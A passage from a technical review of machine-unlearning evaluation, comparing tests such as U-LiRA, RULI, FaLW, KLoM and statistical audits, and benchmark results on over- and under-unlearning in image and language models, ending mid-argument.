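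In the 2024 version of their work, Wang and colleagues looked for over-unlearning without a fixed threshold. They used UnleScore, where a high value means the model has forgotten the sample. Retained samples had very similar scores in retrained models, so they treated a wide spread or a group of outliers in those samples' scores after unlearning as a sign of over-unlearning.

They tested the idea on a fake form of unlearning. They changed the labels on the aeroplane photographs and trained a CIFAR-10 model further on them, instead of removing them from the model. The model's confidence in "aeroplane" should then fall on these images, so they look forgotten even though the model has trained on them again.

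One version relabelled every aeroplane as a car. The aeroplanes' scores rose above those of the retained classes, as intended, but the model also became much worse at recognising real cars and telling them apart from other classes. The retained samples' scores spread over a wide range with no distinct peak. The other version gave each aeroplane a random label. This did not harm any one class in particular, but a small group of retained images had scores that differed from the majority.

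This approach doesn't need a retrained model and works even if something, such as a poor shadow model, shifts the whole scale. It can also detect damage to a minority that barely affects the average. But Wang and colleagues judged the distributions by eye. They gave no rule for how wide a spread is too wide or how far an outlier must be from the rest, so the method has no known false-flag rate. It would also miss damage that lowers every retained sample's fit by a similar amount, because the scores would still be close together.

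The spread of IAM scores alone is a poor guide, since easy and hard samples score differently even when the model fits them equally well. Comparing each retained sample's score before and after unlearning would be fairer. The truck photograph scores 0.75 in the original model, so a score of 0.75 after unlearning would be no cause for concern, but the same score for the unusual photograph would be a drop from 0.92.

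### The cost of moving a threshold

Raising δ1 reduces false flags on forgotten samples but misses more real traces. At 0.35, the perfectly forgotten truck photograph, which scores 0.32, would pass. But the unusual photograph would also pass with a confidence of 0.88, although models that never trained on it have a confidence of only 0.60. That mistake harms the person who asked for the deletion. Lowering δ1 catches smaller traces, but below 0.085 it would flag even the unusual photograph after perfect forgetting. The operator then retrains the model unnecessarily, or unlearns further and causes over-forgetting.

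Lowering δ2 removes many false flags from the retain set, but a sample must then lose more fit before it is flagged. The unusual photograph, which starts at a confidence of 0.99, is flagged below about 0.974 with the CIFAR-100 threshold of 0.78 and below about 0.944 with the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.56. The model still labels it correctly at either confidence, so the lower threshold may be good enough for an operator who cares only about correct labels. Raising δ2 catches smaller losses, but on CIFAR-100 the threshold would soon exceed the average score of a correctly retrained model. Repairing the flagged samples would then require more training on retained data, often for samples that were not damaged.

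## What other tests judge samples one at a time?

A fixed threshold applies the same IAM score cutoff to every photograph, although easy and unusual photographs have different normal ranges. A tester with enough computing power can instead train many models, some with a particular photograph and some without it, to learn that photograph's normal range.

### Comparing two likelihoods

LiRA's models trained with the sample are no longer the right comparison after unlearning, because the model under test trained on the sample and then went through unlearning. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted the attack to this case and called it U-LiRA. For one photograph, the tester does the following:

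1. Train a model on data that include the photograph, then apply the unlearning method to remove it.
2. Train another model on the same data without the photograph.
3. Run both models on the photograph and convert each confidence to a logit, as in LiRA.
4. Repeat this many times and fit a normal distribution to the logits from each group.
5. Run the model under test on the photograph and find the height of each fitted curve at its logit.

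The test then computes

P = L(unlearned) / [L(unlearned) + L(retrained)],

where L is the height of a curve. If P is above 1/2, the tester concludes that the photograph was in the training data. If unlearning matches retraining perfectly, the curves coincide and P is 1/2.

Suppose retrained models give an unusual photograph an average logit of 0.4 (a confidence of 0.60), unlearned models average 2.0 (0.88), and both standard deviations are 1. A tested model with a confidence of 0.90 has a logit of 2.2. At that logit, the height of the curve is 0.39 for unlearned models and 0.08 for retrained models, so P is 0.83. Now suppose the unlearning method lowers confidence much further, and unlearned models average −2.9 (0.05). A tested model with a confidence of 0.05 then has a P of 0.996. P is high in both cases, although the first results from under-unlearning and the second from over-forgetting.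 To tell them apart, the tester has to check whether the unlearned or the retrained models have the higher average logit.

P, like LiRA's ratio, does not measure how much influence remains, because even a tiny shift between two very narrow curves can push P close to 0 or 1.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They produced 40 unlearned models from each by removing different sets of 200 images from one class, for a total of 10,240. They used half of these as shadow models, which gave them 128 responses to each image after unlearning and 128 from models that had never trained on it. They also ran an attack that applies the same rule to every image, for comparison.

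Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs while keeping its outputs on the retain set steady, and a method that drives many parameters to zero while fine-tuning. The single-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time against these two methods, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single-rule attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing a method, though not for confirming that a model has forgotten a particular photograph.

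U-LiRA assumes the tester knows the training procedure and unlearning method and can obtain similar data. An operator has all of this, but an outsider may not. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore distinguishes tests that evaluate an unlearning method from attacks that try to expose a privacy risk, often under tighter constraints.

Even with 128 models in each group, the test's result for a single image can depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one image in 100 models that differed only in the order of the training batches. The average P was above 0.9, but P was below 0.6 for 20 of the models, and the test wrongly classified the image as unseen for 10 of the 100. Those 10 models may well respond to the image as a retrained model would, even though the unlearning method usually fails on it. An operator therefore has to decide whether to judge the method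 or the model that will be released.

The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, PaLM 2, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which were random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then tried to remove one group of planted examples by fine-tuning on the rest of the data. U-LiRA remained at least 80% accurate on the private facts and false answers throughout. Its accuracy on the random strings was lowest after two passes through the data and returned to its original level by the tenth. Hayes and colleagues attribute the rise to over-forgetting, because an extremely high loss also makes a string recognisable.

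### RULI: two tests for two aims

Unlearning can change a model's response to samples it never trained on. Suppose retrained models give unseen cat photographs a confidence of 0.6, and an unlearning method lowers this to 0.3 for both forgotten and unseen cats. An outsider cannot tell which cats were in the training data, so the deletion is private, but the model does not behave like a retrained one. RULI, a framework by Naderloui and colleagues, tests privacy and similarity to a retrained model separately.

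Each test is a game against an attacker, who first chooses a set of target samples. Some targets go into the training data and the operator later unlearns them, while the others never enter the training data. A coin toss then decides which kind of target the attacker has to judge.

- In the privacy game, the attacker gets the unlearned model's output on the target and guesses whether the target was unlearned or never seen.
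- In the efficacy game, the attacker gets either the unlearned model's output on an unlearned target, or the output of a model that has not gone through unlearning on a target it never trained on. The attacker guesses which of the two it is.

Each game has its own likelihood ratio for a sample z:

Λ(z) = p(output | z unlearned) / p(output | z never seen, other samples unlearned)

Ψ(z) = p(output | z unlearned) / p(output | z never seen, no unlearning).

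For the cats, Λ would be about 1 and Ψ would be far from 1. Naderloui and colleagues estimate the distributions with kernel density estimation, which adds up a small bump around each observed value instead of assuming a normal curve. This helps because unlearning can produce responses that don't fit a normal curve well, a problem Hayes and colleagues had noted in their own test.

Naderloui and colleagues present the denominator of Λ as an addition to U-LiRA, whose published algorithm uses retrained models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Hayes and colleagues appear to have taken both groups of responses from unlearned models, a setup close to RULI's privacy test. RULI's efficacy test is the clearer advance, but its reference is not exactly the retrained model. A model that never trained on z may have trained on the rest of the forget set. This difference should matter little for a random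 forget set, but more for a set of similar samples, such as fifty photographs of the same cat.

RULI also focuses on samples likely to be exposed. The researchers ran LiRA with 256 shadow models and selected the training samples it could identify at a false positive rate of 0.01%. This gave them 627 "vulnerable" samples among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and 2,583 among 25,000 CIFAR-100 images. They then mixed vulnerable samples with ordinary ones in the forget set and tested only the vulnerable ones. They suspect that unlearning is harder in such a mixture because each update averages over a batch, which makes it too weak for the samples the model has memorised most.

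The table shows privacy results from a single run on CIFAR-10. GA+ is gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning on the retain set, and NegGrad+ does both at once. "Detected" is the share of unlearned targets that the attack identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | AUC, random targets | Detected, random | AUC, vulnerable targets in a mixture | Detected, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
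| Sparsity | 45% | 1% | 57% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 52% | 3% | 74% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 56% | 7% | 76% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52% | 4% | 78% | 18.5% |

Against gradient ascent, RULI detected at least 20% of the vulnerable targets on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of seven-token sequences that small language models had learned from Wikipedia text. The image results are less precise than they look because, with about 250 unseen targets, a 1% false positive rate amounts to two or three samples, so one unusual image can change the detection rate considerably.

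Averaged over ten runs, detection depended more on the choice of targets than on whether the test was U-LiRA or the newer RULI. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random targets from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable targets, while RULI detected 1.7% and 11.8%. Against the sparsity method, U-LiRA detected slightly more vulnerable targets than RULI (1.6% compared with 1.4%). The results for vulnerable targets therefore apply to a minority of photographs, and the risk for a randomly chosen one is much lower.

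The sparsity method also shows why the privacy and efficacy games should be evaluated separately. On vulnerable targets, the privacy attack was right only 54% of the time, but the efficacy attack was right 81% of the time. An outsider would learn very little about who had asked for a deletion, even though the model's responses clearly differed from those of a model trained without the samples.

Λ and Ψ apply to forgotten samples, so neither detects over-unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues found signs of it by measuring accuracy on vulnerable samples that stayed in the CIFAR-10 training set. The retrained model labelled 96% of them correctly, but the four unlearned models averaged 65%, even though each was at least 94% accurate on the retain set as a whole. RULI's shadow models also provide distributions of responses to each retained sample before and after unlearning, so a tester could look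 for over-unlearning by comparing the two.

RULI needed 90 shadow models for the image experiments. For 1,200 targets, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that it takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. They acknowledge that testing large language models this way may be impractical.

### FaLW: comparing a sample with its class

FaLW, the unlearning method of Yu and colleagues, checks each forget-set sample without training any extra models. It assumes that a correctly forgotten truck should get about the same confidence as trucks the model never trained on. During unlearning, FaLW repeatedly runs the current model on held-out photographs and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its confidence for each class. A forget-set sample with confidence p then gets the score

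z = (p − μ) / σ.

A high positive value indicates under-unlearning and a strongly negative one indicates over-forgetting, so the sign separates two errors that a likelihood ratio leaves mixed together. FaLW does not use a cut-off. It multiplies the sample's unlearning loss by a weight,

w = 1 + sign(z) · tanh(|z|)^(1/B).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. A sample that seems over-forgotten gets a weight near 0, which almost stops its unlearning, and one that seems under-unlearned gets up to twice the normal weight. B is a balance factor,

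B = [N / (C · n)]^τ,

where N is the size of the forget set, C is the number of classes and n is the number of forget-set samples in the sample's own class. With τ between 0.1 and 0.2, as Yu and colleagues recommend, B makes the weight react more strongly for classes that are rare in the forget set, where they found larger errors.

A class average is a poor reference for an unusual sample. In this invented example, unseen trucks have a mean confidence of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and B is 1.

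| Photograph | Confidence after retraining | Current confidence | z | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy truck | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Typical truck | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Truck from underneath | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.24 |

The model has forgotten the easy truck perfectly, but FaLW unlearns it more strongly, which would cause over-forgetting. The truck seen from underneath still strongly influences the model, but FaLW treats it as over-forgotten and nearly stops unlearning it. Tests by Wang and colleagues on unseen images showed that such differences are common.

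The formula has other limits as a test. Confidence can't exceed 1, so no truck in this example can have a z above 1, and even a fully fitted photograph never stands out as extreme. The typical truck has already reached its target but keeps a weight of 1, so unlearning continues at normal strength unless another part of the loss limits it. If unlearning lowers the model's confidence on all trucks, the reference μ falls too, and a damaged response can look normal.

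Yu and colleagues report good results for forget sets as a whole. They removed 20% of CIFAR-100 with SalUn, an existing method that changes only the parameters most relevant to the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set was 62.1% for the retrained model, 59.7% for SalUn and 61.7% for SalUn with FaLW's weights. They also averaged the gaps from retraining in forget, retain and test accuracy and in a membership test. The weights reduced this average from 2.44 to 0.33 percentage points.

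Gradient ascent benefited much less. Its gap fell from 19.07 to 16.47 points, and the model still labelled 90% of the forget set correctly. These measures are all averages, so errors on easy and unusual samples could cancel out. Comparing each sample's z with retrained models' confidence on that sample would have tested FaLW's judgements directly.

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution has no limits. Yu and colleagues therefore tried a beta distribution, which is confined to that range, but the average gap rose from 0.33 to 1.06 points. They attribute this to weights that fluctuated erratically during unlearning. So the normal distribution may be better for guiding unlearning, even if it describes the confidences less accurately.

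Unlearning a sample less aggressively may also fail to protect it. Hayes and colleagues tried a method that stopped unlearning each random string once its probability had fallen to the average in models that never trained on it. Many strings kept losing probability, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

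### Comparing each sample with its own retrained response

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give each sample its own reference. Their measure, the KL divergence of margins or KLoM, uses the classifier's margin, which expresses how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. They produce 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, run them all on a sample x, and compute

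KLoM(x) = D_KL( margins in retrained models ‖ margins in unlearned models ).

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL equals the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². If retrained models have an average margin of 2, unlearned models have an average margin of 4, and σ is 1, the divergence is 2. It is also 2 if the unlearned models average 0, so the tester can't tell from KLoM alone whether a sample's margin is too high or too low, but can tell by comparing the two averages.

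KLoM works for any sample, so it can detect over-unlearning in the retain set and both kinds of error in the forget set. It uses the relative definition of over-unlearning, because its standard is the retrained model rather than a full fit. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile for the forget, retain and validation sets along with the averages, which can hide a minority of samples with large errors.

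KLoM was designed partly to fix a weakness of U-LiRA. If unlearning ruins a model so that it responds at random, the model treats forgotten and unseen images alike. The attacker can then do no better than guess, so the model passes U-LiRA. KLoM would be high for such a model, because its outputs would differ from those of retrained models, which label most images correctly.

By this measure, many earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes a model to match predicted retrained outputs, came much closer to retraining. Its largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained samples. They suspect that fine-tuning reversed some of the original overfitting to these samples. Such a loss of fit would be over-unlearning.

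The predictions behind that method could also replace FaLW's class average. Georgiev and colleagues estimate how much training on each sample i changes the model's output on x, written β_i(x). The predicted output after retraining is

predicted output on x = original output on x − Σ β_i(x),

where the sum runs over the forget set. For a random forget set, a sample's effect on its own output was enough. For a forget set of related samples, the prediction also needed the samples' effects on one another, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence. Each truck would then get its own target, including the one photographed from underneath. The estimates are expensive, however. The researchers fitted them using between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, although an operator can reuse them for later deletions. An approximation with a thousandth of the computation predicted the outputs less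 accurately.

KLoM has no natural threshold for flagging a sample. An operator could compute it between two separate groups of retrained models to see which values arise by chance, then flag only samples that score well above that range. Even then, a flag would describe how an unlearning method usually treats a sample, and the one model the operator releases might differ.

### An audit with a known error rate

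Sarmasarkar and colleagues test claims about an unlearning method rather than judge individual samples, and they control the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. Each claim uses a parameter ε to limit how much the results of unlearning can differ from those of a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. No outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under either procedure as under the other. If ε is 0, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models.

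For the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100, the audit works as follows:

1. Set aside 4,500 candidate images. In each run, train on a random half of them together with the retain set, then unlearn that half.
2. Use 50 such runs to fit two curves for each image, one for runs in which it was unlearned and one for runs in which it was never seen.
3. In ten new runs, name the 1,500 images most likely to have been unlearned and the 1,500 most likely to have been unseen, and make no guess about the rest.
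4. Count the correct guesses. By chance, about 1,500 of the 3,000 should be right.
5. Convert the average count into a lower bound on ε.

If the true ε were no higher than the reported bound, at least this many correct guesses would occur at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the curves fit badly, because the proof uses only the number of correct guesses. A bad fit makes the audit weaker, but it doesn't increase the risk of reporting a bound above the true ε.

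When the candidate images were selected at random, the bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent, 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set, and 142.5 for a method that uses second derivatives of the loss. The last method's formal guarantee holds only for losses with a simple convex shape, which a deep network's loss does not have. These bounds are very large (e^79.5 has 35 digits) because they combine weak evidence from thousands of images. By the researchers' formula, a bound of 79.5 corresponds to about 66% correct guesses, and 142.5 to about 71%. Roughly a third of the guesses about individual images are therefore wrong, and the 5% error rate applies only to the conclusion about the method.

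A low bound does not prove that a method works. For one certified method, the audit returned a bound of about 0 even when the method's guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000. The method may forget far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. On simpler convex problems, the bounds came much closer to the guarantees. A ruined model would also get a low bound, because its outputs would contain nothing the auditor could use. The audit would miss this damage because it does not check retained samples.

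The table compares the tests as their authors used them. The numbers of models come from the image experiments.

| Test | Reference | Models needed | Errors detected | False-flag rate controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Same sample in models that never trained on it | 128 per group for each sample | Under-unlearning and over-forgetting, not told apart | No |
| RULI, privacy | Same sample, unseen, in models that unlearned other samples | 90 shadow models | Either error, if it sets the sample apart from unseen ones | No, only measured afterwards |
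| RULI, efficacy | Same sample in models trained without it, before any unlearning | The same 90 | Under-unlearning and over-forgetting, not told apart | No, only measured afterwards |
| FaLW | Unseen samples of the same class in the current model | No extra models, but held-out data | Under-unlearning and over-forgetting, told apart by sign | No |
| KLoM | Same sample in retrained models | 100 unlearned and 100 retrained | Both of these and over-unlearning, with no sign | No |
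| Audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Candidate images left out of training | 60 runs for each heuristic method | Traces of the forget set as a whole | Yes, at 5%, for the method only |

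## Which unlearning methods make which error?

Wang and colleagues used IAM to compare how well seven approximate methods remove a whole class. They ran each method 100 times per dataset, with ten random seeds for each of ten classes, and averaged the scores of forgotten and retained samples separately. Each cell below gives the average for forgotten samples, then the average for retained samples.

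| Method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.00 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.65 | 0.00 / 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Forsaken | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Boundary unlearning | 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.65 | 0.02 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
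| L-Codec | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 0.01 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.65 | 0.02 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.50 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.01 / 0.83 | 0.01 / 0.65 | 0.00 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.63 |

In 14 of the 28 cases (seven methods on four datasets), the forgotten samples' average is above the lower threshold of 0.1. The retained samples' average is below the upper threshold in only three. Boundary unlearning and SSD have identical results, including standard deviations, on both CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10, so one method's results may have been copied by mistake.

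### How each method goes wrong

Gradient ascent barely changed these models. Retained samples scored about the same as in retrained models, and forgotten samples scored nearly as high. The loss, −log p, helps explain this. Its derivative with respect to the model's raw output for the correct class has size 1 − p, which is 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. Ascent therefore starts very slowly on well-fitted samples and speeds up as the model's confidence in them falls. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing in it stops the ascent.

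Ascent can under-unlearn or over-unlearn. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 it either broke the model or left it close to its starting point, even with extra training steps on the retain set. The results were extremely sensitive to the settings, and there was no clear rule for when to stop. In Dolgova and Stich's couch experiment, ascent over-unlearned, and the model mislabeled a third of the retained couches.

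Forsaken trains artificial gradients meant to erase what the network's neurons memorised about the forget set. On the Purchase dataset, the records it was supposed to forget scored 0.62 and the retained records scored 0.63, so it had forgotten almost nothing.

Fine-tuning causes forgetting only as a side effect of further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes through the retain set at a large learning rate. This was enough on CINIC-10 and Purchase, but about a third of the scale remained on the other two datasets.

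Boundary unlearning moves the border between classes. One version does this by training the model to assign each forgotten sample to the nearest wrong class. A sample gets a wrong label even if it barely crosses the border, so the model might give a cat photograph a probability of 0.50 for dog and still 0.45 for cat, which would count as remaining fit under IAM. This may explain the scores of about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and Purchase.

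Fisher forgetting and SSD both use the average squared gradient on a group of samples to estimate how much those samples depend on each parameter. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the parameters, but less to those that matter to the retain set. SSD shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. This approach is well suited to forgetting a whole class because the network's last layer has separate weights for each class. Retained samples are damaged when the methods change parameters that the forget and retain sets share, which is probably why SSD lowered the retained Purchase records to 0.50.

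SSD may do much worse when it has only a few images of the class it is meant to remove. *UnAct* (2026) varied how many of these images each method could use. SSD needed all of them (500 on CIFAR-100) to come within a factor of two of its best result. With ten or fewer, it did badly even after retuning.

L-Codec selects a subset of parameters, estimates the curvature of the loss for them, and uses that estimate to compute a step towards the model that retraining would give. Because a deep network's loss is not convex, the step can have the wrong size or direction. On the Purchase dataset, L-Codec both under-unlearned and over-unlearned, and the deleted records had a higher average score (0.54) than the retained records (0.35).

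### Do the thresholds favour under-unlearning?

Wang and colleagues conclude that over-unlearning was generally less severe than under-unlearning, but this result is partly due to the thresholds. On CINIC-10, four methods averaged 0.65 on retained samples, just above the threshold of 0.64 but well below the retrained model's 0.72.

Comparing each method with the retrained model treats the two errors more equally. If a method fails when its average is more than 0.05 worse than the retrained model's, there are still 14 failures on forgotten samples, but failures on retained samples rise from three to seven. The failures on forgotten samples are also larger, at 0.31 to 0.68, against 0.07 to 0.27 on retained samples. Under-unlearning is therefore still the more common finding, but by a factor of two instead of almost five.

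Averaging also makes over-unlearning harder to see. If a method lowered five of the 99 retained CIFAR-100 classes from 0.81 to 0.40, the average over all retained samples would fall only to 0.79 and still pass. Ha and colleagues found that damage concentrates near the removed class. The forget-set average is not diluted in this way, because every sample in the set is a target.

Approximate methods can also be expected to under-unlearn because they start from the original model, which still fully fits every sample to be forgotten and whose performance on retained samples has not dropped. A method that stops too early, or is tuned to protect accuracy, leaves the model close to that starting point.

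### How stable is the ranking?

The 2024 version of the benchmark ranked the methods in almost the opposite order. In that version, Wang and colleagues used UnleScore on the same seven methods and measured how well it separated forgotten samples from retained ones. After a CIFAR-10 class was removed, the AUC was 99.9% for gradient ascent and 50.0% for Fisher forgetting. In the 2025 version, Fisher forgetting was the most reliable method and gradient ascent was one of the two worst.

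The change of test could explain part of the reversal for gradient ascent, because a small but consistent drop in confidence can produce a high AUC. It can hardly explain the reversal for Fisher forgetting. If the model had stopped fitting the forgotten class but still fit the others, UnleScore should have separated them easily. The unlearned models probably differed. In 2024, Wang and colleagues suggested that their shortcut for reducing Fisher forgetting's computing time had weakened the method, but the 2025 version describes the same shortcut. The ranking may therefore depend as much on settings as on the methods.

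The 2024 benchmark also covered random samples, which are closer to an ordinary deletion request. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 65% for retraining but only 48% to 53% for the six methods tested, so forgotten images looked almost the same as retained ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 86% for retraining and at most 58% for the six methods. Fine-tuning came much closer to retraining on shopping, hospital and location records, with a gap of no more than seven points. SSD's AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 91% for a whole class to 56% for random samples, so success with whole classes does not carry over to random samples.

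### Language models

Some unlearning methods for language models change only the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on LLaMA-2 7B, the scores of passages the model was supposed to forget stayed at about 0.9. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a similar result on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies. On the forget set, two prompt-based methods were much further from retraining than most methods that change parameters.

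Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a common replacement for gradient ascent. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) explains that NPO weakens its updates once a forgotten text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. This counters gradient ascent's tendency to diverge, but it does not indicate how likely the text would be under a retrained model.

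*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses TOFU to compare NPO with retraining. It scores the overlap between each model's answers and the correct text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Share of data removed | Forgotten text, retrained | Forgotten text, NPO | Retained text, retrained | Retained text, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 64 | 92 | 84 |
| 5% | 39 | 39 | 91 | 55 |
| 10% | 39 | 36 | 92 | 67 |

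NPO mainly under-unlearned when the forget set was smallest. With the larger sets, it closely matched retraining on the forgotten text but badly damaged the model's performance on the retained text. Someone who checked only the forget set would have judged the 5% case a near-perfect success.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 methods on four language models. They measured how much unlearning changed each parameter's average squared gradient on three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text. They then sorted the results into four groups:

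- No effect, if the change was below 1.5% on all three.
- General destruction, if the change on general text was at least three quarters as large as the greater of the other two.
- Partly localised, if the target changed more than the neighbouring subjects.
- Mainly collateral, if the neighbouring subjects changed at least as much as the target.

The table shows one method from each group, used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. RMU alters the model's internal representation of the target text.

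| Method | Group | Fall in accuracy on the target | Fall in accuracy on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | No effect | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| RMU | Partly localised | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | Mainly collateral | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Gradient ascent | General destruction | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Three of the 12 methods had no effect, four were destructive, and only RMU was partly localised. These groups describe changes inside the model, which may not match the harm to its answers. NPO changed the model's internals twice as much for neighbouring subjects as for the target, but accuracy fell less on the neighbouring subjects than on the target.

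This test has no retrained model to compare with. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", points out that the hazardous-knowledge benchmark measures how well a method suppresses a capability and does not define a set of training samples to delete. A method with no effect clearly fails this test. On TOFU, most methods also produced almost no internal change, but Ataee and Triantafillou accept that this may be correct, because removing a small amount of fine-tuning may require little change.

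*ShadowBench* (2026) tested gradient ascent, NPO and a method that combines ascent with training on retained data. It used indirect questions about the forgotten subjects and control questions that unlearning should not affect. On Qwen3-8B, all three methods both under-unlearned and over-unlearned. Accuracy stayed at 58–69% of its original level on the indirect questions and fell to 74–77% on the control questions. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell to 35–40% on the indirect questions but also to 37–52% on the control questions, so general damage to the model accounted for much of the forgetting.

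In these studies, as in the image experiments, gradient ascent is unreliable and a low score on the forget set can hide harm elsewhere. The results do not support a fixed ranking of methods. RMU, for example, had no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B, was partly localised on two Llama models, and caused mainly collateral damage on a fourth model. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that privacy rankings vary with the data, the model and the attack.

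### When deletions follow one another

Deletion requests arrive over time, and a later one can undo an earlier one. In 2024, Wang and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes in turn: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. After each step, they measured the share of aeroplane images that UnleScore could identify as forgotten while mislabelling only one retained image in 100,000. For fine-tuning, gradient ascent, L-Codec and boundary unlearning, this share started above 30%, dropped markedly after they removed cars, then gradually rose as they removed the other three classes. For retraining, it stayed close to 100% throughout.

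Wang and colleagues suggest that cars and aeroplanes share visual features, so removing cars disturbed the model's ability to tell the two apart. They attribute the later recovery to general damage as fewer classes remained. The experiment can't confirm the first explanation, because cars were both the class most similar to aeroplanes and the next one removed. Removing deer second and cars last would have separated the two effects.

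Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, found the same problem with newer methods. They removed three CIFAR-100 classes in each of three rounds. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Method | Retained classes, after round 1 | Retained classes, after round 3 | First three removed classes, after round 1 | The same classes, after round 2 |
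|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 77% | 78% | 1% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| SalUn | 72% | 72% | 1% | 16% |
| SSD | 68% | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| Boundary Shrink | 63% | 52% | 13% | 45% |
| Gradient ascent | 64% | 65% | 16% | 69% |

After the second round, the model unlearned by gradient ascent recognised the first three classes as accurately as the classes it was supposed to keep. With SSD, the forgetting lasted, but accuracy on the retained classes collapsed. The SSD results varied widely between runs.

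SCRUB looks best here, but it failed when Park and colleagues removed individual people, in successive rounds, from a model that estimates age from faces. Retrained models still estimated the right age group for about 72% of the newly removed photographs. SCRUB's accuracy on these photographs was close to that in the first round, at 77%, but reached 100% by the third, which indicates under-unlearning. SalUn's accuracy stayed between 21% and 29%, far below that of the retrained models, which is over-unlearning.

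Repeated requests cause similar trade-offs in language models. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, to four successive sets of news articles. The model's score for retained knowledge fell by 37%. Adding a term that keeps the representations of forgotten and retained text apart reduced this drop to 3%, but forgetting weakened with each request.

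A mathematical guarantee for one deletion does not necessarily hold for a series of deletions. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses methods that, like L-Codec, use the curvature of the loss. Each deletion starts from the approximate model the previous one produced, so errors carry over. If the operator adds noise for privacy and keeps only the noisy model, that noise carries over too.

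A test immediately after deletion may help predict whether a forgotten image will return. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) made 300 successive deletions from image generators and found that some forgotten images returned. Immediately after their own deletion, slightly altered copies of these images were more likely to have a low loss than altered copies of the images that stayed forgotten.

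## Which samples are most often affected, and why?

The original model usually gives similar confidences to the samples in a forget set, but correct unlearning lowers some much more than others. Suppose the original model gives 0.99 to both an ordinary truck photograph and a truck photographed from underneath, while retrained models give them 0.97 and 0.10. In logits, log(p/(1 − p)), both photographs start at 4.60, and correct unlearning lowers the ordinary one by 1.1 and the unusual one by 6.8. An update that lowers both logits by 3 leaves both confidences at 0.83, which is too low for the ordinary photograph (over-unlearning) and too high for the unusual one (under-unlearning).

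Real updates don't move every sample at the same speed, so the size of each error depends on how fast a sample moves as well as how far it has to go.

### Does low confidence mean strong memorisation?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a uniform update inevitably causes both errors within the forget set. Their argument has four steps:

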